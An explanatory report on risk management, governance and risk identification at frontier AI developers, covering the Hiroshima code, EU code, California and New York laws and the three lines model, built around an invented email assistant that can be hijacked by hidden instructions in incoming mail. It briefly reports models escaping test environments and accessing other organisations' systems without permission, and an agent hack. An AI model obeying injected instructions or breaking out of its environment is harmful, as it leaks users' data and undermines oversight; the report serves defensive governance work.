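# Risk management, privacy policies and staff training at developers of advanced AI

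## What a risk management policy is and who asks for one

A risk management policy is a written account of how an organisation finds the harms its work could cause, judges how serious they are and decides what to do about them. Banks, hospitals and airlines have kept such policies for decades. Governments now want the same from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They also want these companies to tell the public what they do with personal data and to make sure their staff know the rules.

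The most concise request for a risk management policy comes from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In October 2023 its leaders issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a list of eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Action 5 covers policies. Companies, universities and public bodies can all endorse the code. Its drafters called it "voluntary guidance" and expected governments to write firmer rules in the meantime.

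### The demands in Action 5

Action 5 contains several demands, the broadest of which is for governance and risk management policies. A developer should set up "accountability and governance processes" to identify, assess, prevent and address risks throughout a system's life, from design and development to deployment and use. It should disclose both these policies and the organisational mechanisms that put them into effect, so a company that publishes a policy but has nobody to carry it out meets only part of the demand.

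Developers should also disclose privacy policies that cover personal data (information relating to an identified or identifiable person), "user prompts" and "advanced AI system outputs". An ordinary website's privacy policy, which deals with names, addresses and cookies, could easily leave out prompts and outputs. But people type medical histories and other people's secrets into chatbots, and the answers may repeat them.

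The risk management policies should be "regularly updated", though Action 5 gives no interval. Developers should also establish "policies, procedures, and training" so that staff know their duties and the organisation's risk management practices. The call for training is a single sentence at the end of the action, and it doesn't specify who needs the training, how often, or how to check whether it worked.

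Qualifiers soften most of this. Developers should disclose privacy policies "where appropriate" and manage risks across the life of a system "where feasible". The code follows a "risk-based approach", meaning that effort should be in proportion to the danger. That principle is sensible, but it lets a developer publish little and still claim to follow the code. The G7 promised to propose monitoring tools, which later led to a reporting framework at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

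### Risk, controls and the five-stage cycle

Suppose a frontier developer lets its assistant read a user's email and send messages in the user's name. A stranger can then send the user an email with hidden instructions, perhaps to forward last month's bank statements, and the assistant may obey them.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out two standard meanings of risk. ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A missed sales target is a risk only in the ISO 31000 sense. The paper gives priority to the safety meaning for frontier AI. That meaning also fits the email assistant, because a leaked bank statement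 harms the user whether or not it affects the developer's objectives.

A control is any measure that lowers a risk or keeps it low. It may be technical, like a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions, or organisational, like a rule that nobody may switch the filter off without a colleague's approval. Mitigation means choosing, applying and maintaining controls. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the controls are working. Suppose, with invented figures, that strangers send an AI assistant 1,000 emails containing hidden instructions in a month, and that without a filter it would follow the instructions in 50 of them. A filter that stops 90 per cent of those 50 leaves 5. That number reflects the likelihood of harm, but the residual risk also depends on how much damage each email does.

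Mitigation in this sense is narrower than what many companies mean by dealing with a risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, which Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) adapt for developers of large models in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Under the framework, a company can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation, because neither reduces harm. For example, insurance would cover the developer's costs from the five emails, but five users would still have lost their bank statements.

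Risk management is a cycle. Standards divide it up differently, but Ziosi and colleagues find five core stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In planning, before any test results come in, the developer of the email assistant writes down what the product is for, who will use it, and how much risk would be too much. The developer also has to consider foreseeable misuse, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Identification then produces a list of what could go wrong, such as hidden instructions, a message to the wrong recipient, or a jealous partner with access to the account. The list also covers existing controls and the likely consequences.

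In analysis, staff estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, for example by sending booby-trapped emails to a test account. In evaluation, they compare those estimates with the criteria set during planning and decide whether to accept or reduce the risk. In mitigation, they reduce it until it is acceptable. They then repeat the process, because a new filter may block legitimate mail or create a new vulnerability. Record-keeping, monitoring and consultation continue throughout.

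NIST's framework groups much the same work under four headings. Govern is for policies, roles and responsibilities, Map for identifying risks in context, Measure for rating a system's trustworthiness, and Manage for deciding what to do. These headings match the five stages only roughly. For instance, setting a limit on acceptable risk is part of planning in the five-stage cycle but part of Map in NIST's framework.

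### An internal policy, a safety framework and a privacy policy

People use "policy" for at least three documents that a frontier developer keeps, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion about what the company has promised.

The internal risk management policy is for staff. It can cover every kind of risk, name the people responsible, and include details that would help an attacker. For the email assistant, it would explain how the filter works and who may change it.

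A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its models. The California statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) uses the term "frontier AI framework", defined as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk is one in which the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The leaked bank statements would fall far below these thresholds, so a framework could comply with the law without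 covering email.

A privacy policy is a public statement of what personal data a company collects, why it collects it, how long it keeps it, and who receives it. If an AI assistant reads users' mail, the policy should say so and say whether the company keeps the contents. The policy can be accurate even if the product is easy to attack.

The published and internal versions of a framework may legitimately differ. California's law lets a developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Barrett and colleagues similarly advise leaving security weaknesses out of public documents, especially where auditors can still see them.

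### Which instruments bind, and whom

| Instrument | Who it covers | Does it bind? | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, Action 5 | Organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems | No | October 2023 |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice, safety and security chapter | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" under EU law | Signing is voluntary; the duties in the EU's AI Act behind it bind | Code: July 2025. Duties: August 2025. Commission's enforcement powers: August 2026 |
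| California's SB 53 | Developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train; the framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | Yes; up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Yes, from its effective date; up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
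| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | No | January 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | No; outside auditors can certify compliance | December 2023 |

The word "voluntary" covers quite different situations in this table. The Hiroshima code creates no obligations, but a developer that declines to sign the European code must still meet the duties of the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. EU law presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American state laws, so the European rules can cover models that the state laws do not.

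ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, much as other ISO standards do for quality or information security. Ziosi and colleagues point out that it mainly addresses narrow AI, meaning systems for one kind of task, and was largely written before general-purpose models arrived. A certificate is therefore decent evidence that a company has an orderly process, but weaker evidence that the process suits a frontier model.

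SB 53 is the oldest of the binding state laws and took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A large frontier developer (one above the revenue threshold) must write, publish and follow a framework on ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside assessors and its internal governance. The first topic is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, which gives voluntary documents such as NIST's an indirect role in the law. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

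California lets each company set its own thresholds for how much risk is too much, and the state's Attorney General can then sue a large developer for breaking them. This makes a company's promises legally binding, which is an improvement on a voluntary code. But it also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a loosely worded promise is harder to break. New York's legislators may have had this problem in mind. California's text covers how a developer "approaches" the ten topics, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* calls for a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. It is not yet clear whether this change in wording will produce better frameworks.

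Neither statute comes close to covering all of Action 5. The ten topics do not include privacy policies, which data protection law governs separately, or staff training, unless one reads it into "internal governance practices". Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the main penalty clauses in both statutes name only large developers.

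SB 53's threshold for catastrophe has already left a gap. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that OpenAI's AI agents carried out a hack in 2026 that the law did not cover. Governor Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. The definitions in SB 53 suggest how this can happen. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk, and deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore fall outside the definition, even if it is expensive and alarming.

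The law was still changing at the end of November 2026. Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The state has since opened a registration portal for large developers, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). California may go further as well. On 18 November it published recommendations for new legislation that include ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

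The federal government has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants it to preserve state laws that are more protective. The White House's September 2026 accord with six technology companies is voluntary. Until Congress acts or a court rules, a large developer has to plan for the state laws as they stand.

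### Why frontier AI is harder to manage than an airliner or a reactor

Much of the method behind these policies comes from older industries. Ziosi and colleagues mention two proposals for frontier AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. Adapting these practices is reasonable, but two features of those industries do not carry over well to AI.

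An airliner is a stable product. It flies with the design that regulators approved, and any significant change to that design goes back to them. An AI model's abilities depend on the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the software around it, so they can change while the model itself stays the same. An email assistant becomes a different product when its developer connects it to the user's bank account, but an annual review might not happen until eleven months later. The state laws partly address this by requiring a fresh transparency report for every new or "substantially modified" model, but the developer's own framework explains what counts as substantial. A new connection to outside software may not count as modifying the model at all.

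The other is the chance to learn from failure. Aviation became safe in large part because investigators studied crashes and airlines changed their practices afterwards. Some of the harms on the Hiroshima code's list offer little chance to do this, such as help with a biological weapon, models that copy themselves, or a chain reaction that affects "an entire city". If a model escaped its developer's control for good, the developer might never get to apply the lesson to a later version.

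Nuclear meltdowns are also too rare to supply useful statistics, but engineers can estimate the chance of one from the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, which they can test by the thousand. Nobody has a comparable list of testable parts for a neural network. Ziosi and colleagues write that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology is changing so fast. For catastrophic risks, NIST advises that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage them, and Barrett and colleagues repeat this advice. To follow it, a developer has to recognise such a risk from test results and argument, before any accident has confirmed it.

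The contrast holds for only some of a frontier developer's risks. The email assistant will send messages to the wrong people often enough for its developer to count the errors, find their causes and test a fix, much as an airline would. The same company has no such record to draw on when it decides how to handle the risk of someone using the underlying model to build a weapon.

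## Who owns the risks and who decides

A test result cannot settle whether a product is safe enough to release. In the invented example, the email assistant with its filter on still obeys hidden instructions in five of every 1,000 hostile emails, and somebody has to decide whether that is few enough. The people who know most about this built the product and want to launch it, and their managers may have promised a date. Companies set up a risk function (the people and committees who manage risk) largely to deal with this conflict of interest.

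### The parts of a risk function

A complete risk function has five parts:

| Part | What it receives | What it decides | Whom it can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner in a product or research team | Test results, complaints and incident reports about one risk | Which controls to build; whether the risk is within tolerance | Staff who work on the product |
| Central risk team | The owners' assessments and the evidence behind them | Common methods; whether to dispute an assessment | Nobody, but it can send an assessment back or refer it upwards |
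| Chief risk officer | The central team's findings and its disputes with owners | What goes to the committees | Risk owners, if the company gives the officer a veto |
| Management risk committee | Disputed cases and risks that several products share | Whether to release, restrict or delay | Risk owners and heads of product |
| Board committee | Reports from management, the chief risk officer and internal audit | How much risk the company will tolerate; whether management has handled it properly | The chief executive and the management committee |

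The risk owner is the named person answerable for keeping one risk within tolerance, the most risk the company has said it will accept. For leaks through the email assistant, the obvious owner is the head of the email product, who controls the engineers, the budget and the launch date. A research lead might own the risk that someone uses the underlying model to build a weapon. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, reviewed how financial firms handle non-financial risks and found that effective firms give ownership to the decision-makers closest to where the risk arises. Where firms spread responsibility across teams and nobody answers for the whole, problems may persist or come back. The review draws on discussions with practitioners, so its findings are experienced opinion rather than measured results.

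A central risk team can see risks that individual owners miss. If one team builds an assistant that reads email and another builds one that pays bills, each owner may rate their own product as low risk. Only someone who looks at both will notice that a hostile email could now trigger a payment. The central team also stops owners from using different definitions of "low".

The chief risk officer needs enough seniority to give the chief executive unwelcome news, and enough job security to keep doing so. Under the *Risk control* guidance of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, as it stood in 2015, a firm should not be able to remove its chief risk officer without the approval of its governing body. The handbook of the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, goes further: in many cases, other disciplinary action against the officer should also need the approval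 of a majority of the board, including most of its non-executive members. AI developers could adopt the same rules immediately at almost no cost.

If the heads of product and research hold most of the seats on the management risk committee, they can outvote the risk officer every time. The company therefore needs a rule for what happens when the officer dissents.

A board committee gives focused advice on risk, but under the PRA's guidance the full board remains ultimately responsible. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice*, which covers cyber risk, asks boards to require formal reports at least every quarter, set metrics and agree tolerances. Quarterly reports suit risks that change slowly, but an AI developer can release a model and substantially change it between two meetings, so its committee also needs a way to meet at short notice.

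### The three lines model

The three lines model groups a company's staff by their relation to the risky activity. The first line carries out the activity and manages its risks. The second line gives the first line expert help, and monitors and challenges its work. The third line, internal audit, independently checks whether controls work and reports to the board, which oversees all three lines.

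*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) was the first detailed proposal for using this model at AI companies. Schuett started from the version published by the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, and asked who would belong to each line.

In a research lab, Schuett put the lowest level of first-line responsibility with the leads of individual research projects. In a large technology company, he put it with the managers of individual AI products, or of the AI part of a larger product. Responsibility then rises through middle managers to an executive such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against splitting responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it.

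He gave the second line to the risk management team and to legal and compliance, and made the chief risk officer solely accountable for the process. The lawyers belong in the second line if they only write opinions, but in the first if they are responsible for ensuring compliance. For any team with "risk" or "safety" in its name, it is similarly useful to ask whether the team can make the decision or only comment on it.

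Schuett also argued that companies should generally avoid giving second-line duties to technical safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because those teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. This part of his proposal fits frontier developers least well, because questions such as whether a model could help with a weapon require technical expertise that a safety team is likely to have and a conventional risk department is likely to lack. A developer that follows his advice must therefore hire people into the risk team who can understand and challenge a safety team's results.

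For the third line, Schuett suggested that large technology companies extend internal audit to AI, since most already had an audit team, and that research labs set up internal audit teams, since most had none. In 2022 he found no public evidence that either group had adopted the full three-lines model.

Guidance differs on how independent the second line should be. In the Institute's version, the first two lines both belong to management. Guidance for banks from the BIS, an institution owned by central banks, describes risk management as a "control function" with a responsibility "independent from management". American banking rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) similarly set separate roles for front line units, "independent risk management" and internal audit. The difference affects whom a company's risk officer should report to, since one who reports to the head of product can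 help but is badly placed to challenge decisions.

Schuett made three main arguments for adopting the model. First, allocating duties systematically can expose risks that nobody covers. For example, the email assistant's product team might assume that the research team has trained the model to ignore hidden instructions, while the research team assumes that the product team will filter them out. Second, internal auditors can discover that a documented control doesn't work in practice. Third, directors get a source of information other than the executives they oversee. Non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise know mostly what those executives tell them.

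### Objections to the three lines

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, but he did find evidence that it is popular. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75 per cent of respondents who had heard of the model said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88 per cent said they had implemented it. Some research covers internal audit alone. In a survey of 37 multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. That sample is small, and a bad audit could also lead managers to believe that risk had fallen. The case for the model therefore rests mostly on reasoning about incentives and information.

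Critics say that the three lines model spreads responsibility too thinly. Schuett quotes two scholars of the model, Davies and Zhivitskaya: "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A product manager may relax because the risk team will catch any mistake, while the risk team relaxes because internal audit comes next. Defenders usually reply that the three lines do different jobs and only the first line owns the risk. This reply works when a company keeps the jobs separate, but many blur them. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) advises care with in-between groups, which firms label "1.5" or "1B", because they can dilute or fragment responsibility. The company behind the email assistant could check for this problem by asking the product team, the risk team and the auditors separately who answers for leaked bank statements. If they give different names, the criticism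 applies to that company.

Critics also complain that extra layers cost money and slow down releases, which is true. Schuett accepts the trade-off and says that for catastrophic risks a company should prefer too much coverage to gaps. That reasoning is harder to apply to minor changes, such as a new button in an email product. A developer can limit the delay by letting risk owners approve routine changes alone and sending only large or disputed ones upwards, although somebody then has to decide which changes are routine. Some of the delay is intended, because a review is only useful if it can hold up a launch.

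Most banks had yet to adopt the model before the financial crisis of 2008, so it can't have reassured them much. This weakens the simple version of the most damaging charge against it, that it gave banks false comfort before the crisis. According to Schuett, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, suggested something similar in 1999, and the first explicit mentions of the model probably date from 2003. But its popularity rose sharply only after the crisis, when regulators began to recommend it and many risk professionals first heard of it.

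Even so, the crisis came partly from widespread failures of risk management, and some of the weaknesses behind such failures persist when a firm reorganises. Schuett reports four that Arndorfer and Minto identified in 2015. Firms rewarded first-line risk-takers for profit. Second-line staff were too close to those risk-takers and often lacked the skills to challenge them. Internal audit depended on the abilities of individual auditors. Schuett mentions bad implementation by the banks as another possible explanation, but this is a weak defence of the model, because it could excuse any failure and because a model's being easy to implement badly would itself be a flaw.

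All four weaknesses could affect an AI developer, and the lack of expertise may well be worse there. Schuett described AI risk management as a profession in its infancy. The second line may also see only what the first line chooses to show it. To judge whether the first line's tests were any good, a risk team needs more than summaries. It needs access to the model, the raw results and enough computing power to run its own tests.

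Some critics want more lines of defense. Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth, made up of supervisory authorities and external auditors, and others have proposed five lines. Schuett was unconvinced that more lines would help, and adding them would not fix a second line that lacks skills or access.

### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) turns much of this into specific duties for developers that sign it. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk (the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models) into four jobs.

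Oversight means supervising the whole process. This is the job of a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or of another suitable independent body.

Risk owners manage the risks and the response to serious incidents. They are executives who also run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research and the head of product, and they delegate parts of this responsibility to operational managers. These executives have the strongest reasons to launch, but they are deliberately given ownership because they can also fix the product. The three lines model assigns risk the same way.

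At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, is responsible for support and monitoring, which includes carrying out risk assessments. That executive must not also be responsible for research, product development or other core business that may produce systemic risk.

Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the process is adequate. Someone such as a head of internal audit is responsible for it, supported by an internal audit function or its equivalent and, where appropriate, by outside help.

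A developer that adopts this arrangement, as appropriate for its models' risks, counts as meeting the requirement to define responsibilities. It may choose a different structure if it shows that the alternative also meets the requirement. The rules are lighter for smaller companies. One board member can take primary responsibility for oversight, and one executive must support and monitor the process. The code does not repeat the rule that this executive stay out of research and product development, which a company of thirty people may be too small to follow.

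Commitment 8 also requires the company's management bodies to oversee the resources these people get, including staff, money, "access to information and knowledge" and computing power. The last two address the worry that the second line sees only what it is shown. Testing a large model takes time on the same scarce chips that researchers want for training, so a risk team without its own allocation has to ask the people whose work it is checking for computing time. A further measure calls for a healthy risk culture, in which staff can challenge decisions and are independent enough to assess risks without bias.

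The code has a gap in how it handles disagreement between the two sides. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories may proceed only when they have judged the systemic risks acceptable. But Commitment 8 does not give the chief risk officer a veto, require dissents to be reported to the board, or restrict who may dismiss the officer. A company could follow the model arrangement fully and still let the head of product overrule the chief risk officer every time they disagree.

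### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to the National Law Review it creates no legal duty or penalty and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as part of a light regulatory approach that Trump called corporate "self-policing".

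Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
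3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

Recent incidents prompted the reference to models breaking into systems. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments. In four of these cases, Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

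This design resembles the three lines model. The internal team does roughly what internal audit does, and the board committee sits where it normally would. But the accord does not call for a separate second line to advise the people running the controls and challenge them before a release. Auditors can report that a control failed, but users may already have the product by then. The accord also does not specify who should own each risk.

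Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 to set dates. According to a White House statement reported by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same day to review its compliance, which is softer wording than for the team and the auditor.

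An auditor hired in December may have to wait until the end of January for the minimum standards to check the company against. More seriously, the National Law Review points out that the accord contains no rules on who qualifies as independent, how to test, or whether anyone must publish the results. It also leaves open what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. Companies could therefore meet every deadline with very different levels of scrutiny, from a demanding auditor and an active committee to a friendly consultant and a one-hour meeting.

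The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Enforcement could come sooner if a company wrote its accord commitments into the framework it publishes under California's SB 53, because the state's Attorney General could then probably hold the company to them.

### Arrangements at three developers

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares oversight at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, review risk determinations, safeguards and deployment decisions. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee receives information about decisions and "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action". At Google DeepMind, several councils review and approve plans for responding when a model becomes dangerous.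 One of them, the AGI Safety Council, also periodically reviews how the company carries out its policy.

OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to overrule management, but it can act only on the information it receives, and reversing a release is harder than preventing one. Google DeepMind's councils approve plans in advance, which is a better time to object. However, the company lists three possible councils joined by "and/or", so an outsider can't tell which would handle a given case or how they would settle a disagreement.

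Anthropic has an unusual post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to appoint one in the 2023 first version of its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping the post and to letting staff tell the officer anonymously about possible breaches. The officer resembles a chief risk officer with a narrower brief, since the policy concerns only catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, but Anthropic revises the policy often, so the latest text is the best source for the officer's exact powers.

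Anthropic (2026) announced in April that the Trust could now request an external review of the company's Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models. The Trust also approves the choice of external reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers are useful because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones, but they don't by themselves let the Trust stop a release.

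All three companies disclose which body oversees management, but not who owns a particular risk in a particular product. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, has found that no developer documents a central risk function.

### The email assistant's release

Safety frameworks deal with severe risks, so a dispute about an email product would probably never reach the bodies these three companies describe, though it would reach similar bodies at a developer that used one structure for all its risks. The company, rules and figures that follow are invented.

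The company has said it will tolerate at most ten successful attacks per 1,000 hostile emails. The head of the email product owns the risk. Her team runs its test, finds five successful attacks and asks to launch on the first of the month.

The central risk team repeats the test, but lets testers reword blocked emails and try again. This time, 20 emails get past the filter. The team sends the assessment back, but the product head refuses to change her rating. She argues that most strangers will send one email and move on, and that a rival is about to launch a similar product. The risk team replies that attackers share what works, so a message that gets past the filter once can be sent to every user the next day.

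The company's written limit doesn't specify how hard the attackers would try, so each side has assumed the level of effort that suits its job. Neither has made a mistake, and more testing won't settle the disagreement, so the chief risk officer takes the case to the management risk committee.

The committee can launch as planned, wait six weeks for a better filter, or launch a restricted version in which the assistant drafts messages but the user must press send. In a trial of the restricted version, the persistent attackers succeed six times per 1,000, because some users press send without reading. The product head dislikes this version because she has advertised the assistant's ability to send mail unaided. The committee votes four to two to launch the full version on time and improve the filter afterwards. The chief risk officer and the head of security vote against.

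Under the company's rules, a written dissent from the chief risk officer suspends the launch until the board committee meets, which it must do within a week. The directors read both sets of results and hear from both sides. They approve the restricted version and allow the full one once it passes the risk team's test. They also rewrite the limit so that it covers attackers who keep trying. The product head still owns the risk and must now make the restricted version work.

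If the rules had not let a dissent suspend the launch, the directors might have learned of it in their next quarterly report, when the full version was already in users' inboxes. An outright veto for the chief risk officer would have ended the matter sooner, but an officer who takes the blame for every leak and gets no credit for a successful product has reason to refuse too often. Product heads may also start to treat safety as the officer's problem, even though they are supposed to own the risk. A temporary veto that lasts until the board decides avoids most of these problems, and in the invented case it delays the launch by at most a week.

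## How risks are found and recorded

Somebody had already recorded hidden instructions as a risk, so the two sides in the email assistant's dispute could argue over five successful attacks or 20. An unrecorded risk has no owner, test or limit. A careful search has five steps: describe the system and its uses, go through lists of known risks, look for unlisted ones, work out how each could lead to harm, and enter the results in a risk register. The email assistant, its developer and their figures are again invented.

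### Describing the system and its uses

A frontier product usually combines a model with tools and software from several suppliers. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list these dependencies or assign responsibility for each connection, so problems in the connections are easy to overlook. The email assistant's description should cover the model, the filter, the link to the mail provider, and the permissions to read, send and delete.

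A risk assessment should also cover people who aren't customers. For a self-driving car, a standard from the engineering body IEEE lists pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers as well as drivers. For an email assistant, the list would include everyone who has written to a user, such as a friend who has never heard of the company but whose email described her cancer treatment.

The EU code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, separates several sources of risk. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as write a convincing letter. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as guess when it is unsure. Affordances are what its set-up lets it do, such as send an email. The context of use is another source. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities and examine affordances and context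 less systematically. That would be a serious omission for the email assistant, because permission to delete mail creates a risk that it will delete the wrong message, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

### Starting from known risks

Several organisations publish lists of AI risks, such as the AI Risk Repository, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogues tactics used to attack AI systems. A team that starts from these lists doesn't have to rediscover known problems, such as attacks that use hidden instructions.

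*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed ten techniques from other industries and strongly recommended sorting risks into categories, partly because this can expose gaps. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, drew a grid with technical causes of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) on one side and paths to catastrophe on the other, and found some combinations for which nobody had described a scenario. The email team could draw a grid with the assistant's permissions on one side and the people affected on the other. When it filled in the cell for "read" and "people who write to the user", it would come across the case of the friend with cancer.

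Good lists of risks take a lot of work. Google DeepMind's classification of risks from language models had 23 authors. Such lists are never complete, though a neat table can make them look complete. Koessler and Schuett therefore advise companies to keep at least two different classifications of catastrophic risks and to review them regularly, for example every three or six months.

### Searching for unlisted risks

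A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured way to start looking for risks. Engineers take each thing a system should do and ask what would happen if it did none of it, more of it or less of it. For example, if an email assistant should reply to a sender, sending no reply could cause a missed deadline, and sending more replies than intended could deliver a private answer to all 200 people on a mailing list. The method requires a clear idea of what the system is for. This is much harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a task like sending a reply, because people use the model for tasks that its developer never planned.

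In open-ended red teaming, testers try to make a system misbehave without a fixed list of failures to look for. The email company could give four testers some test accounts and a week to get the assistant to do anything the company would regret. Suppose one of them asks it to clear out old newsletters and it permanently deletes a letter from a court, because the court uses a bulk-mail address. A security test would probably have missed this, since there is no attacker. But red teams rarely see harms that take months to develop or need thousands of users. They also tend to think of the problems that people like themselves would have, so a team of security engineers may never consider a couple who share an account and are getting divorced.

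The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor at the OECD collect reports of what has gone wrong elsewhere. The EU code also counts near misses, in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". The email team can look for smaller near misses in its own records, such as messages to the wrong David that users cancelled just before sending. Ziosi and colleagues warn that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may favour events that attracted publicity over those that are most likely or most severe. Company records have a similar bias, because cancellations only show mistakes that users noticed.

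Experts can help with risks that have left no records. In the Delphi technique, a company sends the same questions to a group of experts, who answer separately and give their reasons. The company then shares the answers without names, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Everyone can then revise their answers, usually for two to four rounds. The email company might ask fraud investigators and mail administrators which risks are missing from its list, and how quickly criminals would share a hidden instruction that worked.

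According to Koessler and Schuett, the technique is usually more accurate for near-term forecasts than an average of individual guesses or an unstructured meeting. They found only one study of its long-term accuracy, a 30-year exercise on the American mental health profession, in which participants correctly predicted whether a scenario would occur in 14 of 18 cases. That is encouraging, but the organisers supplied the scenarios, so the study is little evidence of whether experts can identify the right risks themselves. Experts find unprecedented events especially hard to anticipate, and those outside the company may lack the confidential information they need.

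Teams use scenario analysis to find risks further in the future. They choose a few driving forces, combine them into several possible futures and ask what could go wrong in each. For the email assistant, the forces might be how much authority users give it and how much of their mail comes from other AI assistants. If both are high, one hostile message could pass from assistant to assistant and trigger payments along the way, with no human reading it. That risk is hard to see in today's product. However, there is little evidence that scenarios made this way come true, and the method can't reveal a risk that depends on a force the team didn't choose.

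### Working out how a risk becomes harm

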